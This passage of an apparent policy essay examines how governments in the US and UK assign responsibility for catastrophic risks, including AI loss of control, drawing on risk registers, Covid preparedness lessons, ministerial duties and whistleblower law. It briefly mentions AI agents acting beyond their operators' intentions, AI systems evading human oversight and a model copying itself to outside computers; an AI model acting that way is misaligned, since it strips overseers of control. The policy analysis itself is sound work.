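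The United States has gone further on paper. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 told the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to assess dangers that could set back civilization or cause human extinction over the next 30 years. The law covers accidental as well as intentional threats from new technology. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which the research organization RAND published in 2024, examined AI alongside supervolcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war, severe climate change and pandemics. RAND said AI could worsen other dangers and destabilize societies, and named human disempowerment, which is close to loss of control, as a possible outcome.

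Switzerland's national risk analysis of 2020 covered 44 hazards, including power shortages and earthquakes, but had no separate entry for AI. It came out two years before ChatGPT, so the omission is weak evidence of how seriously Swiss officials take AI now.

### Did listing pandemic flu help?

Britain has included pandemic influenza in its public register since the first edition in 2008. An older official entry, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, assigned the risk to the health department and gave a worst case of up to 750,000 deaths. The government bought large stocks of antiviral drugs and held a major pandemic exercise in 2016, so at least some spending accompanied the listing.

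When Covid arrived, the UK's main pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was designed for flu. The government now accepts that it wasn't as prepared as it should have been. Five people had run the health department since 2008, so it would have been hard to blame one of them for a decade of weak planning. The health secretary in office when Covid arrived resigned in 2021 for breaking social distancing rules, not over the preparations.

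One case can't show what would have happened without the register, and the preparations for flu may have saved some lives. But the case suggests that making a department responsible for a hazard does little to make any particular person answerable for it. A detailed scenario can also mislead planners into preparing only for that scenario. A register entry that described loss of control only as a model copying itself to outside computers could have the same effect.

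The Covid inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office take over preparation for the largest emergencies, and that outside experts act as red teams to challenge official plans. The UK government kept the lead departments because they have the expertise and contacts, but the Cabinet Office now co-leads on each of these risks. This puts someone closer to the prime minister in charge, but it also lets each lead blame the other.

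### Changing the blame directly

Even without a dissent unit or a scoring system, a government could change officials' incentives by making one person responsible, requiring that person to report to legislators, or protecting staff who give warnings.

Britain has taken a step toward the first. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the prime minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table because the government took AI seriously (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Parliament would therefore know which minister to question after an AI disaster. It is less clear which department should have prepared for one, because that month's AI announcements carried the names of three departments. The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) assigned lead bodies to 46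 types of emergency but did not include AI among them.

If it is unclear which department should lead the response to an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice and coordinates the response in the meantime (Markson, *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*). This may be too slow for a major incident involving AI agents, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns could spread faster and wider than the emergencies that governments are designed to handle.

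A duty to report to legislators can affect an official long before any disaster. In the penalty model's invented example, neglecting the diffuse hazard carried an expected penalty of 0.04 points over four years. If the official must also report on the hazard every year, and each weak report has a 50 percent chance of bringing a 0.2-point penalty for embarrassment, four years of weak reports carry an expected penalty of 0.4 points. That is ten times as much, even though no single hearing would end a career.

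British ministers already do some of this. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government published the 2026 register alongside an annual statement to Parliament on resilience. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about AI agents that had acted beyond their operators' intentions over the summer. He included an incident at the government's own AI Security Institute, though a minister concerned only with avoiding blame might have left it out.

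The following month the Cabinet Office said the government would consider using a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI loss of control. It would also look at how to identify and report near misses, so that officials would have something to investigate before a disaster. Using a cyber bill would fit the prediction that agencies will treat loss of control as a cyber threat, but the announcement describes AI systems evading human oversight, which can happen without an attacker.

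The 2022 American law requires a report to Congress only every ten years. AI could change greatly between two reports, and the officials who wrote the first would probably have left before the second. The law also requires a plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, which is useful but doesn't make anyone responsible for preventing one.

Legal protection for people who warn is weakest for the warnings that matter most here, which are about an agency's priorities. American intelligence employees can take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, but the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An analyst who reported that a colleague had faked a safety test would probably qualify, but one who argued that the agency was paying too little attention to loss of control probably wouldn't. The California law that requires AI developers to report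 serious incidents also protects some of their employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but it doesn't cover federal officials. Even an employee who is legally protected can be quietly passed over for promotion, which is hard for any law to prevent.

The reporting duty looks the most useful of the three, because it doesn't depend on a disaster or a brave employee. It works better alongside the other two, since a named official can't disown the report and protected staff can contradict it. But annual reports can easily become a formality. A minister who must answer only for loss of control may also become as cautious as a drug reviewer. Legislators could reduce that caution by asking in the same hearing what the safeguards had delayed or prevented.
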